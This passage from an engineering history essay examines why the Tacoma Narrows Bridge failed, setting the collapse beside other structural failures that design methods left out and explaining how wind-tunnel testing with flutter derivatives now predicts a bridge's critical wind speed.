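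Theodorsen's formulas would not have helped a bridge designer, because thin-wing theory greatly overestimates the critical speed of a blunt deck. But wind tunnel tests by a Professor Dunn of the California Institute of Technology did reveal the deck's negative damping, and the board included his results in a report dated 28 March 1941, less than five months after the bridge fell. Someone who thought the question was worth asking could have run the same experiment by the end of 1938, because it didn't depend on any later discovery.

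David Steinman, one of the leading suspension bridge designers of the period, later wrote that the problem required "the creation of a new science" combining deflection theory, aerodynamics and the mathematics of vibration (quoted by the American Society of Civil Engineers, ASCE 2021). That is a grand description of what was partly his own work, but he was right that the gap lay between existing subjects. None of those subjects offered a way to predict the air forces on a blunt deck in motion. When Scanlan and his students tried to imitate Theodorsen's theory for bridges in the late 1960s, they had to measure those forces separately for each deck.

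All four senses therefore apply to some extent, but they are not equally important. Nobody knew the air forces on a twisting blunt deck, although a few months of wind tunnel tests could have measured them. Aircraft engineers knew the general mechanism. Bridge engineers had forgotten much of the detail about the hazard itself and judged that the rest did not apply to them. That judgement did the most damage, because an engineer who thought wind-driven oscillation was relevant to large bridges would have had a reason to look for the other missing knowledge.

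### Warnings before the deck went up

The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened in April 1939, and by that summer the engineers at Tacoma had heard rumours of small waves in its deck, according to WSDOT. The contractors did not place the first deck steel at Tacoma until March 1940, so the state had at least six months to reconsider the plate girders, though any change would have cost money that the project did not have. Moisseiff's admission about the Bronx-Whitestone and another bridge at Deer Isle, Maine, came only after the waves had started at Tacoma.

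These modern bridges moved in the wind, which was direct evidence against the idea that wind caused such problems only in the flimsy structures of the past. But they were still standing, so engineers could also cite them as reassurance. According to STRUCTURE, Eldridge told a newspaper that the Whitestone Bridge reportedly bounced as much as his own and that New Yorkers had tried to keep it quiet.

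Popular accounts include a more dramatic warning. Steinman is supposed to have predicted that the bridge would fail at a 1938 meeting of the American Society of Civil Engineers' structural division, with the bridge under construction and Moisseiff in the audience. The story usually goes back to Richard Scott, a historian of suspension bridges, and is weak evidence without a record from the time. WSDOT dates the start of construction to 23 November 1938, which leaves only about five weeks in which the meeting could have happened as described. Steinman had also proposed his own bridge for the Narrows in 1929, so he was not a neutral critic. After the collapse he said that "the entire profession shares in the responsibility", which would be oddly generous if he had given a public warning and been ignored. If he did predict failure, it also matters whether he meant failure by wind, and whether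 he had twisting in mind.

### Farquharson's models

Farquharson came closest to seeing the danger in advance. The Toll Bridge Authority hired him as soon as the hydraulic buffers proved disappointing in May 1940, and he and his students built two models for studies that cost $14,500. One was 8 feet long and reproduced a 160-foot section of the deck at a scale of 1:20. The other was 54 feet long and reproduced the whole bridge. WSDOT gives its scale as 1:200, but a 54-foot model of a 5,939-foot structure has a scale of about 1:110, so either the stated scale or the model's length must be wrong.

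Federal defence research had priority over the bridge, and Farquharson could not finish until 2 November. He reported that the solid girders probably caused the trouble. The state could cut holes in them to let the wind through, or cover them with curved steel to deflect it. On 6 November he met Eldridge and L. R. Durkee, an engineer from the Public Works Administration, and they agreed to begin with deflectors on the south side of the main span. They expected to cover that side in two weeks and the whole bridge in 45 days, but the bridge fell on the morning of 7 November.

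The deflectors were a remedy for the vertical waves, and the federal board later doubted that they would have helped against twisting. Yet Farquharson had seen a model twist. "We watched it," he told reporters afterwards, and he recalled concluding that such a motion on the real bridge "would be the end of the bridge". Smith and Vincent, who later studied the bridge and its models, are quoted by Berchio and colleagues as writing that wind produced only one kind of twisting on either, with a single node at mid-span. A full-length model could therefore reproduce the shape of the motion that broke the deck.

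It is hard to say how firmly Farquharson believed his own prediction. He made the remark after the event, and his behaviour on 7 November does not fit it well. WSDOT reports that even after the twisting began, he expected the bridge to settle down, and he walked out on the deck to fetch the dog minutes before the first section fell. If he had already concluded from the model that twisting would destroy the bridge, the obvious precaution was to close it in strong winds until the deflectors were up. The plan of 6 November looks as if it was meant to fix a nuisance.

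### What four months of waves seemed to show

By the first week of May 1940, it was clear that wind could set the bridge's 2,800-foot span oscillating, contrary to the comfortable view that large bridges were immune to this. The engineers spent money on the problem but did not think the bridge was in danger. They called it "perfectly safe", according to DJC, a Seattle business newspaper. The Toll Bridge Authority was looking into replacing its insurance policies with cheaper ones.

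Eldridge's public explanation of the waves reflected his training in the design method. In a newspaper article reprinted in STRUCTURE, he said that a puff of air swung the main span sideways, which drew the tops of the towers together and lifted the side spans. When the main span swung back, he said, the side spans dropped and a wave began. He attributed the vertical motion entirely to a sideways push, the only effect of wind that the method included. His explanation also implies that harder gusts should cause bigger waves, but the bridge had already behaved differently.

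In a narrow sense the reassurance was correct, because the deck could bear the vertical waves. In findings that Griggs reprints, the federal board said the waves had at times caused high stresses in the girders and very high stresses in the mid-span ties, but it found no evidence of structural damage from them. The mistake was to infer that the bridge was therefore safe in the wind. Nobody had yet seen the deck twist, so four months of observation had provided a great deal of evidence about vertical waves but almost none about how the deck would behave once it twisted.

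Some people with no stake in the design theory were more worried. F. S. Heffernan, whose company supplied the project's sand and gravel, bet a design engineer at one of the contractors that the bridge would not last a year. He won the bet but said he couldn't take the money.

### Whether success breeds overreach

Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about failure for many years, saw Tacoma as one case of a general pattern. In American Scientist he drew on Paul Sibly's 1977 doctoral thesis about structures that failed because their designers had extrapolated from existing practice. Sibly and his colleague A. C. Walker also published a paper on the subject that year.

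The argument is roughly that the first builders of a new type of structure are nervous and leave wide margins, some of them against effects they cannot calculate. The structures stand, and the next generation, which is not nervous, sees the margins as waste and trims them. Each success makes further trimming look safe. Meanwhile, some effect that hardly mattered in the early examples grows until it governs the design, and the inherited calculations leave it out. There is also financial pressure to trim. *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* observes that designers who expect a load but cannot identify it well tend to overdesign, and that economics discourages overdesign.

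Suspension bridges fit this account well. Roebling's successors had decades of sound bridges behind them, and in less than forty years they reduced deck depth from 1/40 of the span to 1/350. Griggs says that Moisseiff extended deflection theory far beyond his own earlier work and that of other engineers. The change that mattered at Tacoma was the loss of two-thirds of the stiffening depth. Moisseiff also lengthened Eldridge's span by 200 feet, and Griggs notes that Theodore Cooper had recommended the same increase for the Quebec bridge that fell in 1907. The parallel is limited, because the extra length added less than 8 per cent to the Tacoma span.

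Petroski also thought that success and failure in bridge building run in cycles of about thirty years, and he compared them with the literary historian Franco Moretti's finding that types of novel rise and fall over similar periods. The usual list of failures is the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and Milford Haven (1970). The intervals are even, but the list is selective, and choosing one famous collapse per generation will produce roughly this pattern. Wind failures of suspension bridges do not follow it. The gaps between Dryburgh, Brighton, Wheeling, Niagara-Clifton and Tacoma are 18, 18, 35 and 51 years. Including all ten of WSDOT's damaged bridges reduces the average gap between 1818 and 1889 to about eight years.

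A list of failures also doesn't show how often a bold step succeeds. When the George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, it had almost no stiffening and a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly twice the previous record. It is still in use. The Golden Gate Bridge opened six years later with an even longer main span. Every large bridge is extreme in some respect, and after a collapse it is easy to pick out the one that mattered. The Tacoma reviewers noticed how narrow the deck was, but they had no reason to connect narrowness with twisting.

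The surviving bridges are weaker evidence for the designers than they look, however. In the 1950s Vincent and Farquharson tested section models of the Golden Gate and the original Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and both models were strongly unstable in torsion. The Golden Gate's owners added a horizontal truss to its deck in about 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still rated its stability in a side wind as only marginally acceptable. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge also survived, though it had oscillated from the start. A count of surviving bridges would include both as successes for a design method that had never examined the motion that threatened them. Petroski's thesis is a persuasive reason to re-examine what a calculation omits whenever a design goes beyond the range of earlier examples. However, an engineer cannot use it to estimate how likely the next step is to fail, and the thirty-year cycle adds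 little to it.

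## Other structures that failed in ways their design method left out

A failure is of the same kind as Tacoma's only if the structure satisfied the design method of its day, correctly applied, and the method could not represent what broke it. This excludes blunders and poor workmanship, as well as cases in which the method included the right quantity but the designer gave it the wrong value. Many of the collapses that people compare with Tacoma had simpler causes, such as bad concrete or a mistake in adding up the loads.

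A failure counts as left out of a design method if an engineer could not have predicted it by changing the numbers in the existing calculation. Without this test, a critic could claim after any collapse that the method left out whatever happened. The Tacoma Narrows collapse meets the test because Melan's equation cannot produce a growing twist for any weight, stiffness or wind pressure.

Five other failures, from 1847 to 2000, also seem to have happened in ways the design methods left out. Because they are famous and resemble Tacoma, they can help show what design methods leave out, but not how often this happens.

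### The Quebec Bridge, which does not qualify

On 29 August 1907 a half-built steel railway bridge over the St Lawrence River at Quebec fell and killed 75 workers. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* puts most of the blame on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who allowed unusually high stresses in the steel and did not have the bridge's weight recalculated after its span grew. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that the designers had assumed a weight of 276 meganewtons, but the finished bridge would have weighed 325, or 18 per cent more. Cooper estimated that this raised the stresses by 7 per cent and let the work continue.

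That summer several of the main compression members began to bow. Engineers Ireland also report that the bow in one of them grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in the two weeks before the collapse. A member near one pier buckled because the light bars that tied its plates together were too weak.

The Royal Commission that investigated the collapse called the assumed weight a "grave error" and judged it large enough to condemn the bridge even if the compression members had been strong enough (findings reprinted in Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2*). Putting the correct weight into the existing calculation would have revealed the problem.

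The commission complicated this verdict by also writing that the profession did not know enough about steel columns "to enable engineers to economically design such structures". That finding concerns economical design. Engineers knew that columns buckle and could have allowed for their uncertainty by using more steel. A safety factor is meant for this case, where the failure mode is known but the columns' strength is uncertain, and Cooper's high stress limits had used up much of that factor.

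### The Dee Bridge and its lopsided load

Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, England, opened in 1846. On 24 May 1847 one of its girders broke under a train, and five people died. Each girder was 98 feet long and consisted of three lengths of cast iron bolted end to end. Cast iron resists squeezing much better than pulling, and bending stretches the bottom of a girder, so the builders gave each one a wide bottom flange (the horizontal plate along its lower edge). They added wrought-iron bars along the sides to help carry the load.

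*Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), a student's case study, reports that Stephenson calculated the girders' strength with a formula based on tests of much shorter girders loaded at their centre. The formula assumes that a girder only bends downwards, but at the Dee the timbers under the track rested on the inner side of the bottom flange, so every train also twisted the girders. According to *Why Things Break* (Petroski, 2007), the prevailing explanation in recent decades has been that this twisting made a girder buckle. Course notes from UNC Charlotte add that the iron bars were attached off-centre and squeezed the girder lengthwise, which made it more likely to buckle.

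If that explanation is right, the formula could not represent the failure. But it is doubtful that the bridge satisfied the design method in the first place. At the inquest the engineer Henry Robertson presented his own calculation, which Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* reproduces from a newspaper. He took the breaking load of one girder as 56 tons at mid-span, or 112 tons for the pair that carried each track. By established practice, the working load should not exceed a third or a quarter of that, which is 37 or 28 tons. He then converted the actual loads into equivalent loads at mid-span:

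deck 9.65 + engine and tender 32 + new stone ballast 12.5 ≈ 54 tons

(The newspaper misprints this total as 37 tons, and it calls Robertson's limit a quarter of the breaking load when it is a third.)

The safety factor was therefore about 2.1. Stephenson had ordered the ballast only that day, to protect the timber deck from hot cinders. Without it the factor was still only 2.7, below the 3 or 4 required by engineering practice. Velez gives about 1.5 for the cast iron alone. Stephenson relied on the wrought-iron bars to raise the factor to an acceptable level but could not calculate how much they helped. According to the analysis in Grace's Guide, the bars did harm, because their ends were attached so high on the girder that tightening them increased the stress in the cast iron.

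The cause is also in doubt. Peter Lewis of the Open University argues that a decorative moulding on the girders concentrated the stress at a sharp corner, where a crack grew a little with each train. Velez notes that three linked trains, weighing roughly 90 tons in all, crossed the bridge safely at its inauguration, and that heavier trains than the last one had crossed since. This is some evidence for Lewis's account, because a girder that carried a heavy train in autumn and broke under a lighter one in spring may well have weakened in between. But the new ballast is a simpler explanation, and some of the broken girder was lost in the river.

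The Dee Bridge jury avoided the question of how the girder failed and found that it was too weak "to bear the pressure of quick trains passing over it". The Bridge Failure Database's *Iron Bridge in Cheshire (Dee River)* lists the cause as limited knowledge, while the database's entry for the Quebec Bridge lists design error. Robertson's figures suggest that both causes applied to the Dee Bridge, which makes it a poor example of a failure that the design method left out.

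### The Comet and the count of flights

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In 1954 one broke up near Elba and another near Naples. The government told Parliament that the official inquiry had attributed the Elba crash to fatigue in the pressurised cabin (Hansard, 1955). Nobody could salvage the wreckage from the Naples crash, so the inquiry could not establish its cause.

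Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading. A paper clip that survives one bend will snap after twenty. Each flight loads an airliner's cabin once, because the crew pressurise it during the climb and release the pressure during the descent.

Engineers mainly judged a cabin by its static strength, meaning its ability to withstand a pressure well above the one it would meet in flight. This test did not account for the number of flights. The court accepted that de Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice, and that the company could reasonably have believed that a successful static test gave enough assurance against fatigue. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on fatigue to 1837, but explains that engineers in the Comet's time still lacked good methods for analysing and testing a design's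 resistance to it.

De Havilland did carry out repeated-loading tests in 1953, but they gave a falsely reassuring result because the test cabin had already been through strength tests at higher pressure. In an invented example, flying pressure stresses the metal at the corner of a window to 70 units, and the metal starts to stretch permanently at 80. A strength test at twice the flying pressure would take the corner to 140 if the metal stayed elastic, but the metal stretches at 80 and the stress rises no further. When the testers release the pressure, the stress falls by the full 140, to −60, which means the surrounding metal now squeezes the corner.

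From then on, each cycle at flying pressure takes that corner from −60 to 10, whereas each flight takes it from 0 to 70 in an aircraft that has never had the strength test. Cracks grow when something pulls them open, so they grow far more slowly in the test cabin than in the aircraft that carry passengers. Aerossurance reports that British rules later required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

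The Federal Aviation Administration's history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how, after the crashes, government scientists put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate flights. According to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, Percy Walker, who led the structures department, agreed at the inquiry that the cabin had not failed before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The Comet that crashed near Naples had flown only about 2,700 hours. Each test cycle stood for a three-hour flight, so these figures are equivalent to 3,000 flights and about 900. If fatigue did destroy the Naples aircraft, a tank test of one cabin could overestimate the life of another by a factor of more than three, and a safe limit on flying hours would have to allow for that.

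The Comet fits this pattern because static calculations don't account for a growing crack. Part of the failure was less excusable, because De Havilland had a test that could reproduce fatigue but ran it on a cabin that earlier loading had made unrepresentative.

### Ferrybridge and the neighbouring towers

On 1 November 1965, three of the eight cooling towers at Ferrybridge C power station in Yorkshire fell within an hour of one another in a westerly gale. Each tower was a concrete shell 375 feet high, 300 feet across at the base and 5 inches thick, thinner for its width than an eggshell. A minister told the Commons a week later that nothing comparable had happened at a British power station before (Hansard, 1965).

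Grace's Guide's *Ferrybridge C Power Station* reports winds of 85 mph and says the towers' design allowed for higher speeds. But the designers had used wind speeds averaged over a minute and ignored shorter gusts. Grouping the towers also changed the wind that reached them.

Neglecting gusts is the same kind of error as Quebec's, because a designer could have corrected it by entering a higher wind speed. It can have a large effect on a tower like this, which relies partly on its own weight to stay up. Wind pulls up on the windward side, the weight holds it down, and the steel bars in the concrete carry only the difference. Suppose the weight presses down with 100 units and the design wind pulls up with 120, which leaves 20 for the steel. A gust 20 per cent faster than the average raises the wind's pull by 44 per cent, to about 173. The steel must then carry 73, more than three and a half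 times as much as before.

The effect of the neighbouring towers is a better match for Tacoma. A calculation for one tower in an open field includes no other towers, so it cannot show how a row upwind speeds up the air in the gaps and sends eddies into the row behind. A designer could have entered a higher pressure, but the calculation would not have shown how high it should be. The government recognised this and told the Lords that the National Physical Laboratory would measure the effect of wind on the towers in the positions where they stood, according to Hansard (1965). By the following year, engineers were examining every tower of 250 feet or more at about 31 power stations, and managers restricted work near them when the wind reached 65 mph, or 50 mph in some cases, according to Hansard (1966).

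Ferrybridge is therefore only a partial example of a failure that the design method left out. The gusts and the grouping of the towers acted together, and it is hard to say whether the towers would have fallen if the designers had allowed for the gusts correctly.

### The Electra's whirling propeller

The Lockheed Electra was an American airliner with four turbine-driven propellers. On 29 September 1959 one broke up over Texas, killing all 34 people on board, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961). Investigators knew that the left wing had come off but could not find out why. *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation* recounts that they were preparing to close the case without naming a probable cause when another Electra lost its right wing over Indiana on 17 March 1960. All 63 people on board died,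 according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961).

A spinning propeller is a gyroscope. If something tilts it upwards, it also swings sideways, and on a flexible mount its hub can trace a small circle, like the axis of a wobbling top. The air pushes on the tilted propeller partly at right angles to the tilt, and this push can point along the circle and add energy. In a simplified balance, where r is the angle of tilt, the air adds 2π·s·r² of energy per turn and damping in the mount removes 2π·c·ω·r². Here s measures the sideways push for a given tilt and grows with airspeed, c is the damping, and ω is 2π times the frequency of the whirl. The whirl grows when

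s > c·ω

A stiff mount keeps ω high, so the whirl dies away. If damage halves the stiffness, ω falls by about 30 per cent or more, and the whirl can start at a lower airspeed. The lower frequency may also be close to a natural frequency of the wing, which then starts to swing. *Braniff Airways Flight 542* gives the same conditions for the real aircraft: damage to an engine's mounting structure, together with high speed or turbulence.

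The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* records the board's conclusion that "undampened propeller whirl mode" broke the wing of the Texas aircraft. Two of the board's findings, reprinted in *1959 — Sep 29, Braniff Air 542 left wing structural failure, crash*, support this. The damage to the left outer engine and the wing was consistent with oscillation, and someone on the ground heard the sound of an overspeeding propeller half a minute before the fuel caught fire. This evidence is circumstantial, but the case is stronger because Lockheed's modifications to the aircraft, which cost $25 million by Time magazine's account, cured the problem.

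Whether the Electra belongs in this section depends on how broadly one defines the design method. Aircraft engineers of the 1950s had a mature theory of flutter, and an engineer who put a softer mount into a model of the propeller and wing could have found the whirl. But if the method means only the checks the aircraft had to pass, and those checks assumed intact mounts, it could not represent what happened. Airlines had flown the Electra for nearly 80,000 hours before the first crash, mostly without trouble, which was good evidence about sound aircraft but very poor evidence about damaged ones.

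### The Millennium Bridge and its walkers

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. An estimated 100,000 or more people came to cross it that day, with as many as 2,000 on the deck at once, according to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*. The deck swayed from side to side so strongly that people struggled to keep their balance, and the owners closed the bridge two days later. *Damper Retrofit of London*, a paper from the company that made the dampers, puts the sideways acceleration at up to a quarter of gravity. The bridge failed to serve its purpose, although nothing broke.

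Walkers push slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, completing about one left-right cycle per second. An engineer who treats this as a fixed outside force will look for resonance near that frequency. On the London Millennium Bridge, the northern span fits best, with a natural sway frequency of 1.05 cycles per second. Yet Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that the northern span moved less often than the southern (0.77) and central (0.49) ones. People walk more slowly in a crowd, which could explain the southern span's movement but hardly the central one's.

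The bridge's engineers tested it with walkers on the deck and found that the crowd acted as a negative damper. When the deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to stay upright, and on average the adjusted steps push the deck in the direction in which it is already moving. The push grows with the speed of the deck. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* derives a simple rule for the result. If N people are walking on a span, its remaining damping is

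ζ·(1 − N/N_c)

where ζ is the damping of the empty span and N_c is the critical number of walkers. Below N_c a sway dies out. Above it, the sway grows until people stop walking or hold on to the rails. This is the same change of sign that occurs in flutter, with the size of the crowd in place of the wind speed.

Researchers still disagree about how the walkers make the deck sway. The usual account is that they fall into step with the deck and so with one another. *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* reports that measurements on several bridges show no such synchrony when the sway begins, and proposes that each person keeps their balance by changing where they put their feet. There can be a critical number of walkers under either explanation.

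The London Millennium Footbridge had natural frequencies and damping much like those of other footbridges of similar span, and several other footbridges had recently swayed in the same way, according to *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005). A 1993 paper by Fujino and colleagues, cited in *Lateral Vibration on a Pedestrian Cable-Stayed Bridge* (2018), had described people synchronising their steps on a congested footbridge. According to Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (2003), researchers had documented the phenomenon but few engineers knew of it. The designers' own account, *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), calls the movements unexpected. The bridge belongs in this section because designers who model a crowd as a weight, or as a fixed rhythm of footsteps, leave out how the crowd responds to the deck.

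### Four kinds of omission

The cases differ in what the design method lacked.

| Case | What the method left out | Kind of omission | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge | Twisting from a load on one side of the girder; possibly growing cracks | A force; possibly a change over time | Doubtful |
| Comet | Cracks that grow with each flight | A change over time | Yes |
| Ferrybridge | Wind disturbed by neighbouring towers | An interaction between structures | In part |
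| Electra | Propeller whirl on a weakened mount | A feedback between structure and air | Yes, if the checks assumed intact mounts |
| Millennium Bridge | Walkers' response to the sway | A feedback between structure and crowd | Yes |
| Quebec Bridge | Nothing essential; the assumed weight was too low | None | No |

Tacoma Narrows belongs in the same category as the Electra and the Millennium Bridge. The categories overlap somewhat, since the Electra's whirl flutter also required the engine, propeller and wing to interact, and the mount to change over time.

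### What a larger safety factor would have covered

Extra strength helps against a force the design left out if it is in the right place. A girder with thicker flanges can carry more twisting as well as more bending, even if nobody calculated the twisting. If the Dee Bridge's girder buckled, stronger iron of the same dimensions would have helped much less, because the buckling of a slender part depends on its stiffness and shape.

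Lowering the stress also helps against fatigue, because the number of cycles a metal part survives falls steeply as the stress rises, often roughly as the fourth power or faster. At the fourth power, a cabin with 30 per cent less stress lasts about four times as long, so 900 flights would become about 3,700. To reach 30,000 flights, the designer would have to cut the stress to about 40 per cent of its original value, which would make the cabin very heavy. Without some measure of fatigue, the designer would not know whether a 30 per cent reduction was enough.

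At Ferrybridge, whether a safety factor would have been enough depends on where the designer applies it. With a factor of 2 on the steel, which seems generous, the example tower would not have survived a gust 20 per cent above the average. The same factor on the wind's pull would have covered that gust easily, and might have covered the neighbouring towers too.

Extra strength does little against a feedback, just as it would have done little at Tacoma. The margin that matters is again how far the structure stays below its critical airspeed or number of walkers. At the Millennium Bridge, the critical number of walkers rises in proportion to the damping. The engineering firm Arup aimed for 15 to 20 per cent of critical damping in the sideways modes below 1.5 cycles per second. If the empty bridge had 0.5 per cent, a plausible figure for such a structure, this would multiply the critical number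 of walkers by 30 to 40.

### What tests of the separate parts would have found

The foundry that made the Dee girders tested them with the load placed symmetrically. Velez suggests that the same test with the load on one side of the bottom flange might have exposed the weakness. Testing a single part will often reveal the effect of a force the design omitted, if the tester knows how the finished structure will load that part.

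Testing a single part can also reveal fatigue, but less easily. A former apprentice recalled in IMechE's *Readers letters* that in September 1954 de Havilland was repeatedly pressurising sample windows and escape hatches, each bolted to a steel frame. A steel frame does not stretch as a cabin's thin skin does, so the stress at the corner of a window may be quite different in the aircraft. The Comet crashes led engineers to test whole aircraft, not just components, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

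Testing parts separately is least effective at revealing failures caused by interactions and feedback, just as tests of a clamped model and of a deck in still air cannot reveal flutter. An Electra wing on a test rig, a propeller on a stand and an engine mount under load could each have passed. Shaking the empty Millennium Bridge and measuring footsteps on solid ground would not have given the critical number of walkers, because finding it requires people walking on a deck that moves. A wind tunnel test of a single Ferrybridge tower could have given an accurate pressure for a tower standing alone, but that pressure would have been wrong for a tower in the second row.

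## How engineers vouch for a bridge in winds it has never met

A bridge may stand for decades before it is exposed to the strongest wind its designer allowed for, so engineers must predict its behavior in that wind from tests under other conditions. At Tacoma they relied on a static calculation, which could not represent flutter. Engineers now test small models in light wind in wind tunnels and use a rule called similarity to predict from the results how the full-size bridge will behave in a storm.

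### Similarity

Engineers can use the onset condition for torsional flutter, A₂* = 4Iζ/(ρB⁴), to convert the wind speed at which a 1:50 model begins to flutter into the bridge's critical wind speed, which is not simply 50 times higher or the same. The right-hand side contains two numbers without units, the damping ratio ζ and the mass ratio I/(ρB⁴), which compares the deck's resistance to rotation with that of the surrounding air. The left-hand side, A₂*, depends on the deck's shape and the reduced wind speed U/(fB). A model with the same shape, mass ratio and damping ratio as the bridge should therefore begin to flutter at the same reduced wind speed.

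Suppose that an engineer builds a 1:50 model of the Tacoma deck, 0.24 metres wide, and mounts it on springs so that it twists 2.5 times a second. The twist begins to grow when the wind in the tunnel reaches 2.8 metres per second, or 6 mph. The reduced wind speed is then

2.8 / (2.5 × 0.24) ≈ 4.7

The real deck was 12 metres wide and twisted about 0.2 times a second, so it would reach the same reduced wind speed at

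4.7 × 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 metres per second, or 25 mph.

The model's mass per metre must also be 1/50² of the bridge's, and its moment of inertia per metre 1/50⁴. For Tacoma, that means about 3.7 kg and 0.025 kg·m² per metre.

A model of an entire suspension bridge must also account for gravity, because much of the bridge's stiffness comes from the weight that tightens its cables. Gravity is the same in a wind tunnel, so the model's natural frequencies rise only with the square root of the reduction in size, and wind speeds fall by the same factor. At a scale of 1:100, a wind of 5 metres per second in the tunnel represents one of 50 metres per second at the real bridge.

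| Number | What it compares | Can a wind tunnel match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced wind speed, U/(fB) | Time for one oscillation and time for air to cross the deck | Yes |
| Mass ratio, I/(ρB⁴) | Inertia of the deck and of the air | Yes |
| Damping ratio, ζ | The structure's damping and the damping that would just prevent oscillation | Roughly |
| Reynolds number | Inertia and viscosity of the air | No |

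The Reynolds number is proportional to wind speed times width. In the 1:50 example, the model is 50 times narrower than the bridge and its wind is 4 times slower, so its Reynolds number is 200 times too low. Matching the bridge's Reynolds number in ordinary air would take a wind of about 560 metres per second. That is faster than sound, and air flows quite differently at such speeds.

Engineers accept the mismatch because air breaks away from a deck's sharp edges on both the model and the full-size bridge. In *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* (1976), Scanlan thought that models between 1:25 and 1:100 had only minor problems of this kind, but warned that viscosity might distort the results at 1:300 or smaller. But by 2002 he called the sharp-edge argument a "mostly unverified assumption" and suspected that the errors might be worse for structures that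 move in the wind. He added that wind tunnels cannot properly reproduce full-scale turbulence either.

### Why engineers had to measure the coefficients

Theodorsen could calculate the air forces on a moving thin wing because the air follows it closely and leaves smoothly at its rear edge. The effects of small movements also add together, so one set of formulas covers every thin wing.

Air separates from a blunt deck at the windward edge, and the force on the deck depends on where the separated flow goes next. No formula comparable to Theodorsen's gives that force, so Scanlan and his students kept the form of Theodorsen's equations but replaced the calculated coefficients with flutter derivatives measured on models.

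As the reduced wind speed rises, A₂* becomes positive for many bridge decks, including Tacoma's, but never for a thin wing that twists about its centre line. An engineer who used the wing's value could never predict that a deck would flutter by twisting alone. For this reason, *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* calls the use of wing coefficients for bridges "incorrect".

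The drawback of measurement is that an engineer who changes the girders or closes a gap in the roadway may have to test again.

### From a slice of deck to a critical wind speed

The engineer begins with the site and estimates the strongest winds likely from each direction during the bridge's life. Weather stations often measure wind close to the ground, where it is slower than at deck height. Over open water, the average speed grows roughly in proportion to ln(z/z₀), where z is the height and z₀ is a measure of the roughness of the surface, about 0.004 metres for a sea in a gale. For a deck 60 metres up and an instrument at 10 metres, the ratio of the speeds is

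ln(60/0.004) / ln(10/0.004) ≈ 1.23

so a storm that measures 80 mph at the instrument blows at about 98 mph at the deck.

The engineer next tests a section model, a rigid copy of a short length of the deck. The engineer holds it still at various angles to the wind and measures the steady lift, drag and twisting moment. These measurements show whether a strong wind could twist the deck steadily until its stiffness can no longer resist the twisting, a failure called torsional divergence.

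The engineer then measures the flutter derivatives on a moving model. *Efficacy of the Implied Approximation in the Identification of Flutter Derivatives* (Chen and Kareem, 2004) describes two ways to do this. In a forced test, a machine moves the model in a set pattern while instruments record the force of the air on it. In a free test, the engineer displaces a model mounted on springs, releases it and records how the motion grows or dies away. Forced tests give very reliable results and make the size of the motion easy to control, but free tests are simpler and more common.

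For example, a model with a damping ratio of 0.5 per cent loses about 3 per cent of its swing in each cycle in still air. Suppose it loses only 1.2 per cent in a certain wind, which corresponds to a damping ratio of 0.2 per cent. The air must have supplied the difference. If the model's mass ratio is 6.2, as it was for the Tacoma deck, then

A₂* = 4 × 6.2 × (0.005 − 0.002) ≈ 0.07

Repeating the test at other wind speeds gives a curve of A₂* against reduced wind speed. The calculation removes the effects of the model's own weight, springs and damping, so only its shape has to match the bridge, though the doubt about the Reynolds number remains. This makes section models cheap and easy to alter.

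A deck that can both move vertically and twist has eight flutter derivatives, and engineers use eighteen when sideways movement matters too. Measuring all eight in one free-vibration test requires an approximation, because the model vibrates in two modes with different frequencies and the derivatives depend on frequency. That makes sixteen unknowns, but the recorded motion provides only eight independent values, so engineers assume that the same eight derivatives apply to both modes.

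Chen and Kareem checked this assumption by starting with known derivatives, calculating the motion they would produce, and recovering the derivatives from that motion by the usual method. The recovered values matched the originals very closely for a wing, a deck made of two boxes, and a rectangle ten times as wide as it was high. This is good evidence for fairly flat decks, but none of these shapes was as blunt as Tacoma's. The check also left out errors in recording the motion, which become more serious near the critical wind speed, where one of the two modes dies away too quickly to measure well.

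The engineer then uses a computer to apply the measured forces to each short length of the full-size bridge's deck and add up their effects on dozens of natural modes. At each trial wind speed, the program finds the frequency and damping of every resulting motion. The forces depend on the frequency, which in turn depends slightly on the forces, so the program repeats the calculation until the two agree. The critical wind speed is the lowest speed at which any motion has zero damping.

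A bridge's calculated critical speed must exceed the strongest wind expected at the site by a margin that the design code sets. The margin allows for errors in the coefficients and in the estimate of future storms. Tacoma Narrows would have failed the check even with no margin, since its calculated critical speed was 29 mph and the site had storms of more than 50 mph.

For some major bridges, engineers also test a model of the whole structure. It costs far more than a section model because its mass, stiffness, damping and shape must all be to scale. But the test includes the towers and cables, and shows whether the calculation combined the slices correctly.

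### Evidence that the method works

The best-known check of this kind concerns the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, which had the world's longest suspension span when Scanlan wrote in 2002. He cites two groups of researchers whose calculations came "well within 10%" of the measured response of a 1:100 model of the whole bridge.

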